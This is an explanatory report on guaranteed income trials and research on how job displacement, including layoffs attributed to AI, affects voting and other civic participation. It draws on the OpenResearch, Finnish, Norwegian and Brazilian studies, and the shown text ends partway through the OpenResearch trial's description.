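# Guaranteed income experiments and civic engagement after job displacement

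## Guaranteed income, job displacement and civic engagement: the terms and the trials

A guaranteed income experiment gives a group of people regular cash without conditions and compares them with similar people who do not get it. Governments, charities and universities have run more than a hundred such experiments in the United States since 2017, mostly to find out whether the money reduces poverty or makes people work less. A few researchers also recorded whether recipients voted, followed the news, trusted officials or spent their time differently. Those records are relevant to whether people would remain active citizens, able to check the companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI), if AI took many people's jobs and payments replaced their wages.

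Guaranteed income has become a practical question because employers now cite AI when they cut jobs and the heads of AI companies talk about payments to everyone. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count from the US outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, put the job cuts that employers announced in November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% on October. Employers blamed AI for 28% of them, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and these employers included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives Challenger's total for January to November as 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts. These figures rely on employers' own explanations, and blaming AI may be more flattering than admitting weak sales. Human Resources Director's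 *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argued in October that labor data did not support the attributions. Announced cuts for the year were also running 41% below 2025, and unemployment stood at 4.1% in October. Mass unemployment from AI has therefore not arrived, but AI executives are making proposals in anticipation of it. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, and that Elon Musk, whose companies also build AI, wants a government-funded "Universal High Income". Google has helped to fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026).

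### Guaranteed income and its relatives

A guaranteed income is regular cash for a chosen group of people. It is unconditional, meaning recipients can spend it as they choose and keep it whether or not they work, with no duties such as proving they are looking for a job. Organizers choose the group by income, place or circumstance. Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation*, reviewed 105 US programs and found some for pregnant women, some for people who had been in prison and some for young people leaving foster care. Just over half of the programs with published criteria set an income test.

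A universal basic income goes to everyone in a territory. The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Mureithi's article, defines it as cash paid regularly to each individual, regardless of their means or whether they work. Journalists often use "universal basic income" and "guaranteed income" interchangeably. Marketplace, for example, called the Bay Area pilots universal, although they paid a limited set of participants. The difference affects what a trial can prove. Paying a thousand people leaves wages, prices and taxes where they were. Paying everyone requires taxes to fund it, and if many people then worked less, employers might have to raise wages, as Landry (2024) points out in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*. A universal payment would presumably change politics too, because every voter would have a stake in its size, and a trial with a few thousand recipients cannot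 reproduce that.

Under a negative income tax, the payment shrinks as earnings rise. If the full payment is $1,000 a month and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of wages, someone with no wages gets $1,000, someone earning $600 gets $700, and someone earning $2,000 gets nothing. Under a guaranteed income, all three would get the full $1,000. The US government ran four randomized experiments on negative income taxes between 1968 and 1980, and the Canadian government sponsored another, according to *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the plan for a much later American trial. The governments ran these early experiments to learn about hours of work.

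Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time, normally on condition that the recipient looks for a job, and it stops when the recipient finds one. From 2017 to 2018, Finland tested dropping those rules by giving 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as the ordinary unemployment benefit, with no duty to seek work. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024) explain in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* that people on the ordinary benefit lost it when they found a job and risked sanctions if they stopped looking, while the 2,000 kept their €560 in either case. Of the 2,000, only those who found work ended up with more money than they would have had without the experiment.

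A household can use a one-off windfall to clear a debt but cannot count on another to pay next year's rent. Examples include a lottery prize, a tax refund and the $1,200 that the US government sent to most adults in the spring of 2020. Economists have learned a good deal about income by studying lottery winners, but Landry cautions that winners may behave differently from people who receive continuing payments.

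### Labor displacement

Labor displacement is the loss of a job or occupation because employers no longer need people to do the work. It excludes quitting and dismissal for misconduct. Most figures in public debate are broader. *Right on Time* (2026), a report from Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, puts the number of American workers laid off or fired each year at 21 million. That total includes people fired for lateness and people whose old jobs will reopen when demand recovers. The Challenger figures count announced job cuts, which companies may carry out slowly, only in part, or by leaving vacancies unfilled.

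AI can also shut people out of work without displacing them in this strict sense. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts lays nobody off, but graduates who would have taken those jobs go without the wage. CFi.CN notes research that found larger effects on workers early in their careers. The distinction matters for civic life because a person who loses an occupation after twenty years also loses colleagues, a routine and perhaps a union, which someone who never entered it did not have.

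### Civic engagement and its parts

Civic engagement is taking part in public life by voting, contacting officials, signing petitions, attending meetings, volunteering and following public affairs. Researchers on cash payments measure some of these acts directly, along with the attitudes and resources behind them. The OpenResearch study, a US trial that ran from 2020 to 2023, has the fullest set of measures. It gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. Its plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, includes the wording of the questions, which helps define the terms.

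Turnout is the share of eligible people who vote in an election. The researchers took it from official records because people in surveys often say they voted when they did not. Marginal voters vote in some elections and not others, so their turnout is the easiest to change. Interviewers also asked about eight other acts: signing a petition, joining a demonstration, going to a political meeting or rally, contacting a politician, contacting the media, expressing political views online, giving money to a cause, and trying to persuade others to vote for a party or candidate. A separate question covered neighborhood matters, such as talking with a city council member about a local problem.

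Attention is how closely a person follows public affairs. Participants rated their attention to national political news on a five-point scale and tried to name the offices held by the German chancellor of the day and by John Roberts, the chief justice of the United States. Two questions are a limited test of political knowledge, and neither is about technology.

Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand and influence politics (internal efficacy) and that officials respond (external efficacy). Someone who agrees that politics is too complicated for a person like them scores low on internal efficacy, and someone who agrees that officials do not care what people like them think scores low on external efficacy.

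Trust also has two forms. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliament, courts and government. The American participants rated their trust in politicians, Congress, the legal system, their state and city governments and the news media from 0 to 10. Interpersonal trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Trust is an attitude, and a trusting person may do any amount of civic activity, including none.

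The last part is time. The OpenResearch team had participants keep diaries of how they spent the day, which show whether people who work less spend the freed hours on meetings and volunteering or on something else.

Political scientists have two main explanations of why a payment might change civic engagement. According to the resource model, people take part in politics more when they have more money, time and skills. The other explanation is an interpretive effect, in which the way a benefit is given, whatever its amount, changes how people see government and their own standing. Hirvonen and colleagues present both. Claimants who must report to an office, prove they are looking for work and fear a sanction may conclude that the state regards people like them as suspects, while those who simply receive the money may conclude that it regards them more favorably. On an opposing view, which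 Hirvonen and colleagues call paternalistic, directive welfare programs draw people into public life by requiring them to take part in something.

### Public scrutiny

Public scrutiny is the public's ability to find out what powerful bodies do, judge it, and impose consequences on them for it. With AI, the powerful bodies are the companies that build the systems and the governments that buy, promote or regulate them. Much civic engagement, such as coaching a youth football team, does not act as a check on either. Scrutiny requires time, information, independence from those under scrutiny, channels for action, and motive.

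People need time to read, write and attend hearings and meetings, and they must be free when these take place. They need information about what a system does, who decided to release it and what has gone wrong since. For AI, the developer holds much of that information. They need enough independence to criticize a body without risking their livelihood. An employee who fears dismissal lacks this, and a person whose income comes from that body may lack it too. They need channels through which their disapproval can have consequences for somebody, such as elections, courts, regulators, newspapers and strikes. They also need a motive, such as a personal stake, a sense of duty or anger, and that motive fades if they expect nothing to come of their efforts. External efficacy roughly measures that expectation.

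Nobody has to meet all five alone. A reporter who has time and information can inform voters who have neither, and the threat of losing their votes makes a minister read the report. So an average can mislead. If a payment left most recipients as politically active as before but turned one in two hundred into a persistent local campaigner, a survey would very likely miss the change, even though it might matter a good deal.

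Of the five, independence is the one on which the cash trials provide the least evidence. OpenResearch's participants rated how warmly they felt toward the president, their governor and their mayor, but their payments came from non-profit organizations, not from the officials they were rating.

A woman who votes in every election but follows no news counts as a success in turnout figures. She does not know which candidates, if any, want outside testing of AI systems, so her vote puts no particular pressure on anyone over AI. Worse, it may reward or punish officials for things outside their control. The OpenResearch plan cites research on retrospective voting which suggests that happier voters look more kindly on incumbents, even those who had nothing to do with their mood. Her vote has some value as a threat, because politicians cannot be sure she will stay uninformed if a scandal breaks.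 But that threat does less than scrutiny would, and a rise in turnout without a rise in attention is weak evidence that the public has become better at holding those in power to account.

A person who comes to trust officials more may check them less, because the trust removes a reason to look. Most writers on democracy would still count that trust as a gain, and it does help in one respect, since people who think officials are honest are more likely to believe a complaint will get an answer. Cao and Athey (2024) found a similar loss of vigilance in a field experiment with 14,000 registered US voters in the two weeks before the November 2022 election. They sent some of the voters a message about how both parties oversee the count, and among those voters the share who fully trusted the result and did not vote went up. Cao and Athey suggest that moderates felt less need to turn out once they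 believed the process was fair. The experiment shows that trust can rise while vigilance falls, but not how often this happens, because it tested one message about one kind of trust, and voting is only one way of checking officials. Whether such trust is a loss depends on whether officials deserve it, which people who have stopped checking are unlikely to find out. A rise in trust therefore cannot automatically be counted as a gain or a loss for scrutiny.

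### How to read a randomized trial

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets the money from a pool of people who qualify, and the rest form the control group. The two groups therefore start out alike in age, income and interest in politics, apart from chance differences. A later difference between them should come from the payment, provided the groups are treated the same in every other respect. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* notes that Finland's government tightened its job-search rules partway through the experiment, but only for the control group. Later comparisons there mix the effect of the payment with the effect of the stricter rules.

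The average effect is the recipients' average minus the control group's. A three-point average effect on turnout could mean a small change in everybody, or a large change among marginal voters and none among others. Researchers check by splitting the sample into subgroups, but with enough splits, some subgroup will show an effect by chance. Landry mostly leaves out subgroup results for that reason, and the OpenResearch team declared in advance that it would treat its own as exploratory unless it had specified otherwise.

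A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. If 40% of the control group votes and 44% of recipients do, the effect is four percentage points. A newspaper may call the same result a 10% increase, which is also correct but sounds much bigger.

Effects on attitudes need a different unit, the standard deviation, because one survey may measure trust from 0 to 10 and another from 1 to 4. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If ratings of the courts out of 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, a payment that raises the average rating by 0.25 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person in the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile, a change hardly anyone would notice in daily life.

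The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the draw many times. For a difference between two shares, it is roughly √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where p is the share who vote and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true effect. Researchers call an effect statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, and they say they can rule out a larger value, such as a rise of ten percentage points, when the interval excludes that value.

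The larger a trial's groups, the smaller the effect it can detect. If half the control group votes in an election, OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls give a standard error of 1.9 points, so the confidence interval extends almost four points to either side. In Finland, where Hirvonen and colleagues could compare the 2,000 recipients with 173,222 other unemployed people, it extends a little over two points. The typical American pilot is far smaller. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) collected 30 randomized pilots with results on employment. The median pilot had 151 recipients, and the median control group had 175 people. Groups of that size give an interval of about 11 points each way, so researchers could distinguish an increase in turnout from chance only if it were larger than that. Accounting for people's past voting can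 narrow these intervals, but not enough to make a sample of 151 adequate.

A finding of "no significant effect" is good evidence that the effect is small or absent if the confidence interval is narrow and around zero, but we learn almost nothing from it if the interval is wide. A team that tests twenty outcomes should also expect about one to look significant by luck, and OpenResearch planned corrections for this within each family of related questions.

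Dropouts can also distort the results. In the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate a dropout rate, an average of 37% of participants dropped out of the data. In a large Los Angeles trial, 55% did. If the people who drop out are also those who have given up on politics, a survey of those who remain will overstate civic engagement, and it will misjudge the payment's effect if recipients and controls leave at different rates. Official voting records largely avoid this problem because they include people who stopped responding to surveys.

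### The trials

Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, count at least 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, in 33 states and the District of Columbia. The pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. The count includes only payments that have a start and an end date and do not vary with anything the recipient does, so it leaves out the negative income tax experiments, Alaska's yearly dividend and the casino income that some Native American tribes share among their members. Stanford's Basic Income Lab uses a looser definition and lists 181 programs. The Economic Security Project counts more than 250, including other kinds of cash pilots.

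The average pilot on Corinth and Mayhew's list paid $616 a month for about a year and a half, and 30 of the 122 had fewer than 100 recipients. Rodriguez and colleagues found that private donors were the only funders of about half of the programs they reviewed, and governments were the only funders of 11%. All 30 randomized pilots with employment results ran at least partly during the pandemic or the high inflation that followed, when other government money was also reaching poor households.

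Very few of the 122 measured civic outcomes. Only 52 have published results for individuals, and only 35 of those used random assignment. *Effects of Recent Guaranteed Income Pilots in the United States* (Peng, Hahm and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 American studies of cash that people received from 2020 on, a wider group that includes research on stimulus checks and the expanded child tax credit. It sorts outcomes under labor, finance, health, education and relationships, with no heading for politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman and colleagues' paper on the OpenResearch study, is the only one of the 26 that examined political attitudes and participation. The closest any other study on the list came was the Los Angeles trial, which recorded how recipients got on with their neighbors. A literature review by the University of Chicago Inclusive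 Economy Lab (2025) covers employment, housing, education, finances, contact with the justice system and health, but no civic outcomes. Peng and colleagues list only each study's main outcomes, so some pilots may have asked about volunteering without the review mentioning it.

The gap is understandable. Funders want to know about poverty and work. Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues' *Guaranteed Income*, the academic article behind their brief, observes that organizers often describe pilots as community development and then judge them by economic or public-health measures. A year-long pilot may also fall between national elections, and one with 150 recipients would be too small to detect a plausible change in turnout.

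The evidence on civic life comes from a handful of places, and only two of them ran trials. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* bases its political results on repeated surveys, official voting records and five rounds of long interviews. The Finnish government set up its experiment to learn whether it could simplify social security, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland’s Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*, and Hirvonen and colleagues later matched the participants to the voting register. The Alaskan and Cherokee payments are standing policies without a randomly drawn control group, so researchers have to use other states, other families or earlier years for comparison. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* uses the Cherokee payments to study parents and their children, and Behavioral Scientist's *It’s Time to Rethink What Counts as a Voter Turnout Strategy*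 gives the payments' average size.

| Place | Years | Amount | Recipients | Payer | Civic outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas (OpenResearch study) | 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month; $50 for the control group | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 at the start; 2,000 controls | Non-profit organizations | Turnout records, eight political acts, neighborhood action, knowledge, attention to news, efficacy, trust, time diaries |
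| Finland (Finnish experiment) | 2017–2018 | €560 a month | 2,000 unemployed people; 173,222 controls on ordinary benefits | The Finnish state | Turnout records; survey questions on efficacy and trust |
| North Carolina (Eastern Cherokee) | Standing policy | About $4,700 a year on average | Members of the tribe | The tribe, from casino profits | Voting by parents and by their children |
| Alaska | Standing policy | Varies by year; $1,606 in 2019 | Every resident | The state's oil fund | Turnout |

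## What losing a job does to political participation

Guaranteed income can keep displaced workers active as citizens only if losing a job makes them less active and money is part of the reason. Neither condition is obvious. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and described people who lost interest in politics along with their work. Later researchers found places where turnout rose with unemployment. According to *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation* (Azzollini 2021), the American political scientist Steven Rosenstone gave the dispute its present form in 1982, when he sorted the competing claims into two accounts, withdrawal and mobilization.

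### Withdrawal and mobilization

According to the withdrawal account, unemployment leaves people with fewer of the resources they need to take part in politics. Rosenstone argued that people out of work are busy keeping "body and soul together" and have little attention to spare for a remote event like an election. Besides losing income, people who feel they have failed at work may lose political efficacy, both internal and external.

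People who lose a job also lose the workplace. *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024) reviews research that treats the workplace as somewhere people learn to take part in politics, because they hear colleagues argue about it, learn to organize and coordinate, join unions and see the people around them vote. If this is right, losing a job should reduce participation most among young people, who have not yet formed a habit of voting that could last through a bad year.

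Employers can also influence how their workers vote. *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models how workers who depend on one dominant firm come to vote for the firm's interests, either on their own or because the firm influences their expectations. They may then oppose policies they would otherwise support. Using American voting records, the paper links greater power of this kind to higher Republican turnout. Leaving such a firm therefore removes a source of political pressure as well as contact with colleagues.

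According to the mobilization account, people who lose a job have a new reason to vote. They may want the government to create work, or blame it for the layoff and want to punish it. They also have more free time and do not lose wages by going to vote. Someone who claims benefits for the first time may start to notice what governments do.

Both processes can occur in the same person, so the dispute is about which is stronger, for whom, and for which forms of political participation.

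### Past unemployment and voting in Europe

Azzollini tested whether people who had once been unemployed voted less, even after they had found work again. The European Social Survey interviewed 78,718 people in 26 countries between 2008 and 2016. It asked whether they had voted in the last national election and whether they had ever been out of work for more than three months, or for more than a year. Azzollini kept only surveys from within a year of an election, so that a spell of more than a year would have begun before the vote, and adjusted for class, income, education, age, current employment and several other predictors of turnout. People with no spell longer than three months had an estimated 85.1% chance of voting, compared with 76.1% for people with a spell of more than a year.

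That is a gap of nine percentage points, although Azzollini and the announcement from Oxford University's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science both write it as 9%. The announcement adds that the gap widens to 13% where unemployment is low and narrows to 6% where it is high. Those figures are also percentage points, but they come from different calculations. The 13 comes from a comparison of large regions, in which the gap falls from 13.5 points to 4.7 as regional unemployment rises from about 3% to 20%. The 6 comes from a comparison of countries, in which the gap falls from 11.2 points to 5.9.

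The nine-point gap is probably too large. In Azzollini's main regression, long-term unemployment multiplies the odds of voting by 0.87. An 85% chance of voting is odds of about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives about 5 to 1, or an 83% chance, so the regression implies a gap of about two points between otherwise similar people. The regression also gives almost the same odds ratio for short and long spells of unemployment, while the published percentages for the two groups differ by three points. The most likely explanation is that the percentages still include some of the differences in class and schooling that the regression was supposed to remove. The regional pattern remains after the correction but is weaker. The coefficients imply a gap of about five points where unemployment is 3% and none where it is 15%.

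Azzollini attributes that pattern to stigma. In a town where nearly everyone works, people without a job tend to blame themselves, but where many others are also out of work, they are more likely to blame the government. Azzollini cites American research that similarly found that people currently out of work voted more when unemployment was high, because challengers stirred up their anger at the incumbent. But Azzollini's study measured unemployment rates, not stigma, and it also cites a European study by Marx and Nguyen in which high national unemployment made unemployed people withdraw more. If stigma is the cause, the first people displaced by AI may withdraw the most, because US unemployment is still close to the low end of Azzollini's regions.

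### Following the same people over time

Azzollini compared different people, which can get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a town has 500 settled residents and 500 precarious ones. Among the settled, 90% vote when they have a job and 5% are unemployed. Among the precarious, 60% vote when they have a job and 20% are unemployed. Suppose too that losing a job makes everyone two points more likely to vote. Turnout is then 68% among the 125 unemployed people, because 100 of them are precarious, and 76% among the 875 employed people. In a survey, turnout would be eight points lower among the unemployed, even though losing a job made each of them more likely to vote.

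Researchers can adjust for age or education, but not for traits that nobody recorded, such as chronic illness, a chaotic childhood or a dislike of institutions. To remove the effects of traits that don't change over time, they can follow the same people through several elections and compare how often each person votes while unemployed and at other times.

Grøtting's master's thesis used Norwegian administrative records of people's monthly employment status and whether they voted. The sample covered 977,404 people aged 25 to 62 in 27 mostly large municipalities in the 2015, 2017 and 2019 elections. People who were unemployed in the month of the election were 14.3 percentage points less likely to vote than others. Adjusting for age, income, education, place and similar factors cut the gap to 3.1 points. When Grøtting compared the same people across elections, the gap reversed. They were 2.5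 points more likely to vote when unemployed, or 2.1 points after accounting for earlier spells of unemployment. People who later lost their jobs were already voting less while employed, so most of the raw gap predated their unemployment.

The increase was also short-lived. An unemployment spell that ended within the year before the election raised turnout by 0.7 points, one that ended the year before that raised it by 0.3 points, and older spells had no effect. Grøtting suggests free time or a fresh grievance as causes, and either would fade once the person was back at work. Norwegian survey evidence is at least consistent with the free-time explanation, since about half of nonvoters in 2019 said they had not had time to vote.

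Studies elsewhere that used the same approach still find a fall in turnout. Grøtting puts the Swedish and British estimates at between 1.5 and 3 percentage points. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), which uses repeated interviews with the same people in British household surveys from 1991 to 2020, finds an average fall of 5% of a standard deviation, or about two points if three-quarters of the sample voted. Among people aged 20 the fall was 21% of a standard deviation, or about nine points, and after 35 there was little or no effect. The first spell of unemployment reduced turnout the most, and among people under 35 the effect lasted up to five years.

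Grøtting attributes part of the disagreement to annual records, which cannot show whether a person lost the job before or after the election. That may be right, but differences between Norway and Britain could also explain it. The Norwegian study compares each person's voting with their own normal level over four years, so it would miss the harm if unemployment at 19 stopped someone from ever forming the habit. It also cannot separate the effect of unemployment from that of something else that happened at the same time, such as a divorce. Still, the best-designed studies put the effect on adult voting somewhere between a fall of three points and a rise of two and a half. Most of the large raw gap in turnout reflects who becomes unemployed, so no payment that begins after a layoff could close that part.

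Young people are the exception. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the people who lose out will be at the age when the British data show the most harm.

### Political acts other than voting

Hardship seems to reduce voting but increase some other kinds of political participation. *Personal crises reduce voter turnout—but can spur other political action, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) reports on work by Christopher Ojeda, Jamila Michener and Jake Haselswerdt, who counted the crises that Americans in two large surveys had been through in the past year, such as losing health insurance or falling behind on rent. They checked turnout against official records. People with five crises were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to vote than people with none, after adjusting for income, education and earlier voting. But people with more crises were more likely to contact an official,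 join a protest or work on a campaign. Ojeda's explanation is that a vote is too general to fix an eviction, while a call to a council member might help.

Crises that people connected with the pandemic were associated with higher turnout, perhaps because the government was so plainly involved. This would be consistent with hardship mobilizing people when they can see who is responsible for it. All of these figures are correlations, and the surveys did not record how severe a crisis was. People who protested also tended to vote, so hardship probably pushed some people out of politics and others further in, rather than shifting them from voting to protest.

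### Mass layoffs in Brazil

The most detailed evidence on people whom hardship makes more politically active comes from Brazil. Economists linked the country's registers of party members and candidates from 2000 to 2020 with employment records for every formal worker. They studied workers aged 25 to 50 who lost full-time private jobs between 2009 and 2011 in mass layoffs, where a firm with at least 30 workers dismissed at least 30% of them in a year. A firm in that much trouble is unlikely to choose whom to dismiss by their politics. The economists matched each of 944,214 laid-off workers with a worker of the same sex and education in the same state who kept a job that year and had similar age, pay, length of service and firm size. Before the layoffs, the two groups joined parties and ran for office at almost identical rates.

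The laid-off workers' earnings fell by 45% in the first year, and seven years later they were still 15 percentage points less likely to hold a formal job than the workers they had been matched with.

Laid-off workers became more involved in politics. In each four-year election cycle after the layoffs, about 141 in every 10,000 people in the comparison group joined a party, and the layoffs raised that number by roughly 18, or 12%. About 23 in 10,000 of the comparison group ran for their local council, and the layoffs raised that number by about four, or 18%. The effect on candidacies grew from 6% in the first cycle to 28% in the third. Laid-off workers were also 18% more likely to give money to a campaign and about twice as likely to take a paid job on one.

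The economists explain this by what a person gives up to enter politics. Let *w* be the old wage, *w′* the wage in a new job, λ the chance of finding one, *b* the rewards of politics and *h* the share of working time that politics takes from someone with a job. A layoff then changes the net benefit of entering politics by

*h*(*w* − λ*w′*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − λ)*b*.

The first term is about income. The more a worker expects to lose from the layoff, the less they give up by spending time on politics. The second is about time, because someone who finds no job can spend the whole day on politics and gain more of its rewards. Neither term can be negative, so a layoff never makes politics less attractive in this model. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out the shame, exhaustion and lost confidence that the withdrawal account focuses on.

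The income term fits the data on candidacies well. Layoffs raised candidacies by more than 30% among workers whom the economists expected to lose the most income and had no effect among those expected to lose the least. Council pay also mattered. Brazilian councilors earn on average about two and a half times the local wage for roughly four days of attendance a month, and the law caps their pay at a level that rises with the size of the municipality. Layoffs raised candidacies by more than 30% where the cap was highest and had no clear effect where it was lowest.

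Candidates who ran because of a layoff were better educated than those in the sample who would have run anyway, averaging 12 years of schooling against 10.9. They were also younger and more often women, and they had earned more than their age and education would predict. After a layoff, workers with a university education became about 25% more likely to join a party or run for office, while the increase was below 10% for those who had not finished high school. In municipalities where falling labor demand cut the employment rate by one percentage point, elected councilors were also better educated, with 0.14 more years of schooling on average.

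A stronger field of candidates is good for public scrutiny, since Brazilian councilors are supposed to monitor the mayor. But some laid-off workers may join the mayor's party in the hope of a municipal job, which would give them a reason not to criticize the mayor. Relative to the usual rates, layoffs raised membership of the mayor's party by 24% and membership of all other parties by 12%, which does not look like punishment of the people in charge. In Brazil, even losing candidates are more likely to get a public job if their party wins.

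The study's findings on unemployment benefits are the most useful for guaranteed income. Brazilian workers could claim benefits again only if 16 months had passed since the layoff that led to their last claim. The economists compared people laid off in the 60 days before that cutoff with people laid off in the 60 days after it, two groups that differed in little except eligibility. Over the next four years, the eligible group worked 0.68 fewer months and earned about 2,190 reais less, but received about 2,100 reais in benefits, so they had about the same income and more free time.

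In Brazil, people who claimed payments while out of formal work were 4.3% more likely to join a party. Their candidacies rose by 6.2%, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. All of the gain was among people with at least 12 years of schooling, who were 6.2% more likely to join and 13% more likely to run. Less educated workers had just as much extra time, but their participation did not change. So a payment that frees time can bring people into politics, but in Brazil it brought in those who were already best equipped for it. The payments lasted only three to five months and, unlike a guaranteed income, required claimants to be out of formal work.

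### Elections after layoffs, automation and AI

Layoffs can also affect elections by changing who turns out. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) used the official notices that US employers file ahead of large layoffs, comparing counties that received them with similar counties in the same state that did not. After the notices, Republican votes fell and Democratic votes rose, mostly without affecting who won. The shift came from changes in turnout, not from voters switching parties. Layoffs can therefore lower turnout among one party's voters while raising it among the other's in the same county. The paper also found that the shift led to no policy change in the transfer payments people received.

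There is less evidence of an effect in other places. *Do mass layoffs affect voting behaviour?* (Braakmann and Vermeulen, 2023) found no evidence that layoff announcements hurt the governing party in four British general elections from 2010 to 2019. Ohio's voter files for 2000 to 2024 show hardly any change in new registrations after recessions or mass layoffs. These studies count everybody in an area, including the majority who kept their jobs, so they could easily miss a real effect on the few hundred who lost theirs.

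Voters' reactions to job losses also depend on the cause. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes research led by the political scientist Leonardo Baccini, in which Americans turned toward authoritarian leaders more when companies moved jobs abroad than when automation threatened their jobs, although automation tends to destroy more jobs. One possible reason is that people can blame a company or a trade deal when a factory moves abroad, but have no obvious target when a machine replaces workers. If so, displacement by AI might produce less anger, and therefore less political mobilization, than its scale would suggest. But people may find it easier to assign blame for AI than for earlier automation, because a handful of well-known companies and executives are behind it. The research also concerns which leaders voters favor,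 which is weak evidence of whether they will go to a meeting or question a minister.

Survey experiments on AI and job loss need to be kept apart from evidence on people who actually lost their jobs. The European, British, Norwegian and Brazilian data all end by 2020, so they include hardly anyone displaced by today's AI. Survey experiments can provide evidence about AI sooner. Researchers tell a random half of their respondents that AI will replace many workers, or ask them to imagine losing their own job to it, then compare the two halves' satisfaction with democracy or intention to vote. This isolates the effect of a belief, which matters because many more people will fear displacement than experience it. But the respondents still have a salary and colleagues, and they aren't having job applications rejected. The experiments can detect the alarm and grievance that might mobilize people,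 but can hardly detect withdrawal from politics, which builds over months. They also measure intentions rather than behavior.

### What money could repair

Income is the one loss from a layoff that cash replaces directly. Azzollini estimated that household income accounts for about 13% of the voting gap for short spells of unemployment and 26% for spells of more than a year. At 26%, replacing all of the lost income would close a little over two points of the nine-point gap, or about half a point if the true gap is nearer two. Even the larger effect is smaller than the OpenResearch trial could reliably detect in turnout. Azzollini's estimates may be low, because they use income at the time of the interview, often long after the spell, and because nearly a fifth of respondents did not report their income. They also leave out arrears and debts, the sort of crisis that Ojeda and his colleagues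 link to not voting.

Rosenstone's results offer some support for the idea that cash helps people vote after losing a job. According to Grøtting, Rosenstone found that people who had been unemployed for more than 16 weeks voted about as much as everyone else, and attributed this partly to benefit payments, which had begun to arrive by then. But Norway and Sweden have similar institutions, and unemployment raised turnout in one and lowered it in the other, so good benefits cannot be the whole explanation.

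Cash also gives people more time if it lets them work less or search longer for a job. The Brazilian result suggests that some of them, mostly the educated, will use that time for politics.

In Europe, the participation gap between unemployed and employed people is smaller in regions where jobs are scarce, even though being out of work there is at least as expensive. This suggests that people withdraw mainly because they lose status, which money does not cover, rather than income.

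People who lose a job also lose their colleagues. Grøtting cites a Swedish estimate that unemployment lowered turnout less among people whose former coworkers voted a lot, perhaps because they kept some of the habit, but the result was too weak to rule out chance. A monthly payment does not replace coworkers, a daily routine, or a union's meetings, voting advice and power to call a strike. It may restore some lost status through the interpretive effect. If so, dropping the requirement to prove a job search, as the Finnish experiment did, could help even when the amount stays the same.

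## Voting

Governments record who votes, so researchers can measure the effect of cash on turnout more reliably than its effect on other kinds of civic engagement. Two randomized trials have used those records. In Illinois and Texas, $1,000 a month for three years had no detectable effect on whether low-income adults voted. In Finland, an unconditional €560 a month seems to have raised turnout among unemployed people by about three percentage points, though the statistical evidence for an increase is weak. Neither trial was large enough to measure small changes in turnout, so both results could reflect the same modest effect.

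### The OpenResearch study

The OpenResearch study was open to people aged 21 to 40 whose household income in the previous year was no more than three times the federal poverty line. The team's plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing. An extra $1,000 a month might have made them lose that help, which can take years to get back.

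Two non-profit organizations recruited most participants by sending letters to 1,138,130 addresses in a mix of city, suburban and rural counties. The letters offered "$50 or more" a month for three years and did not mention $1,000, partly so that people who received $50 would not resent it and change their behavior. About 38,800 people filled in the online questionnaire, and 12,745 of them qualified. Other participants came through social media or an app for checking food-stamp balances. Most households did not respond to the letter, and participants were more likely than other eligible people in the same counties to have a college degree. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the result applies most directly to people who would answer such a letter.

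Interviewers enrolled 3,000 people between October 2019 and October 2020, in person until the pandemic began and then by telephone. Everyone started on $50 a month. The researchers put participants into groups of three with similar incomes and backgrounds, then randomly chose one person from each group to receive $1,000 a month while the other two stayed on $50. Participants who knew each other got the same amount, so that friends would not compare unequal payments.

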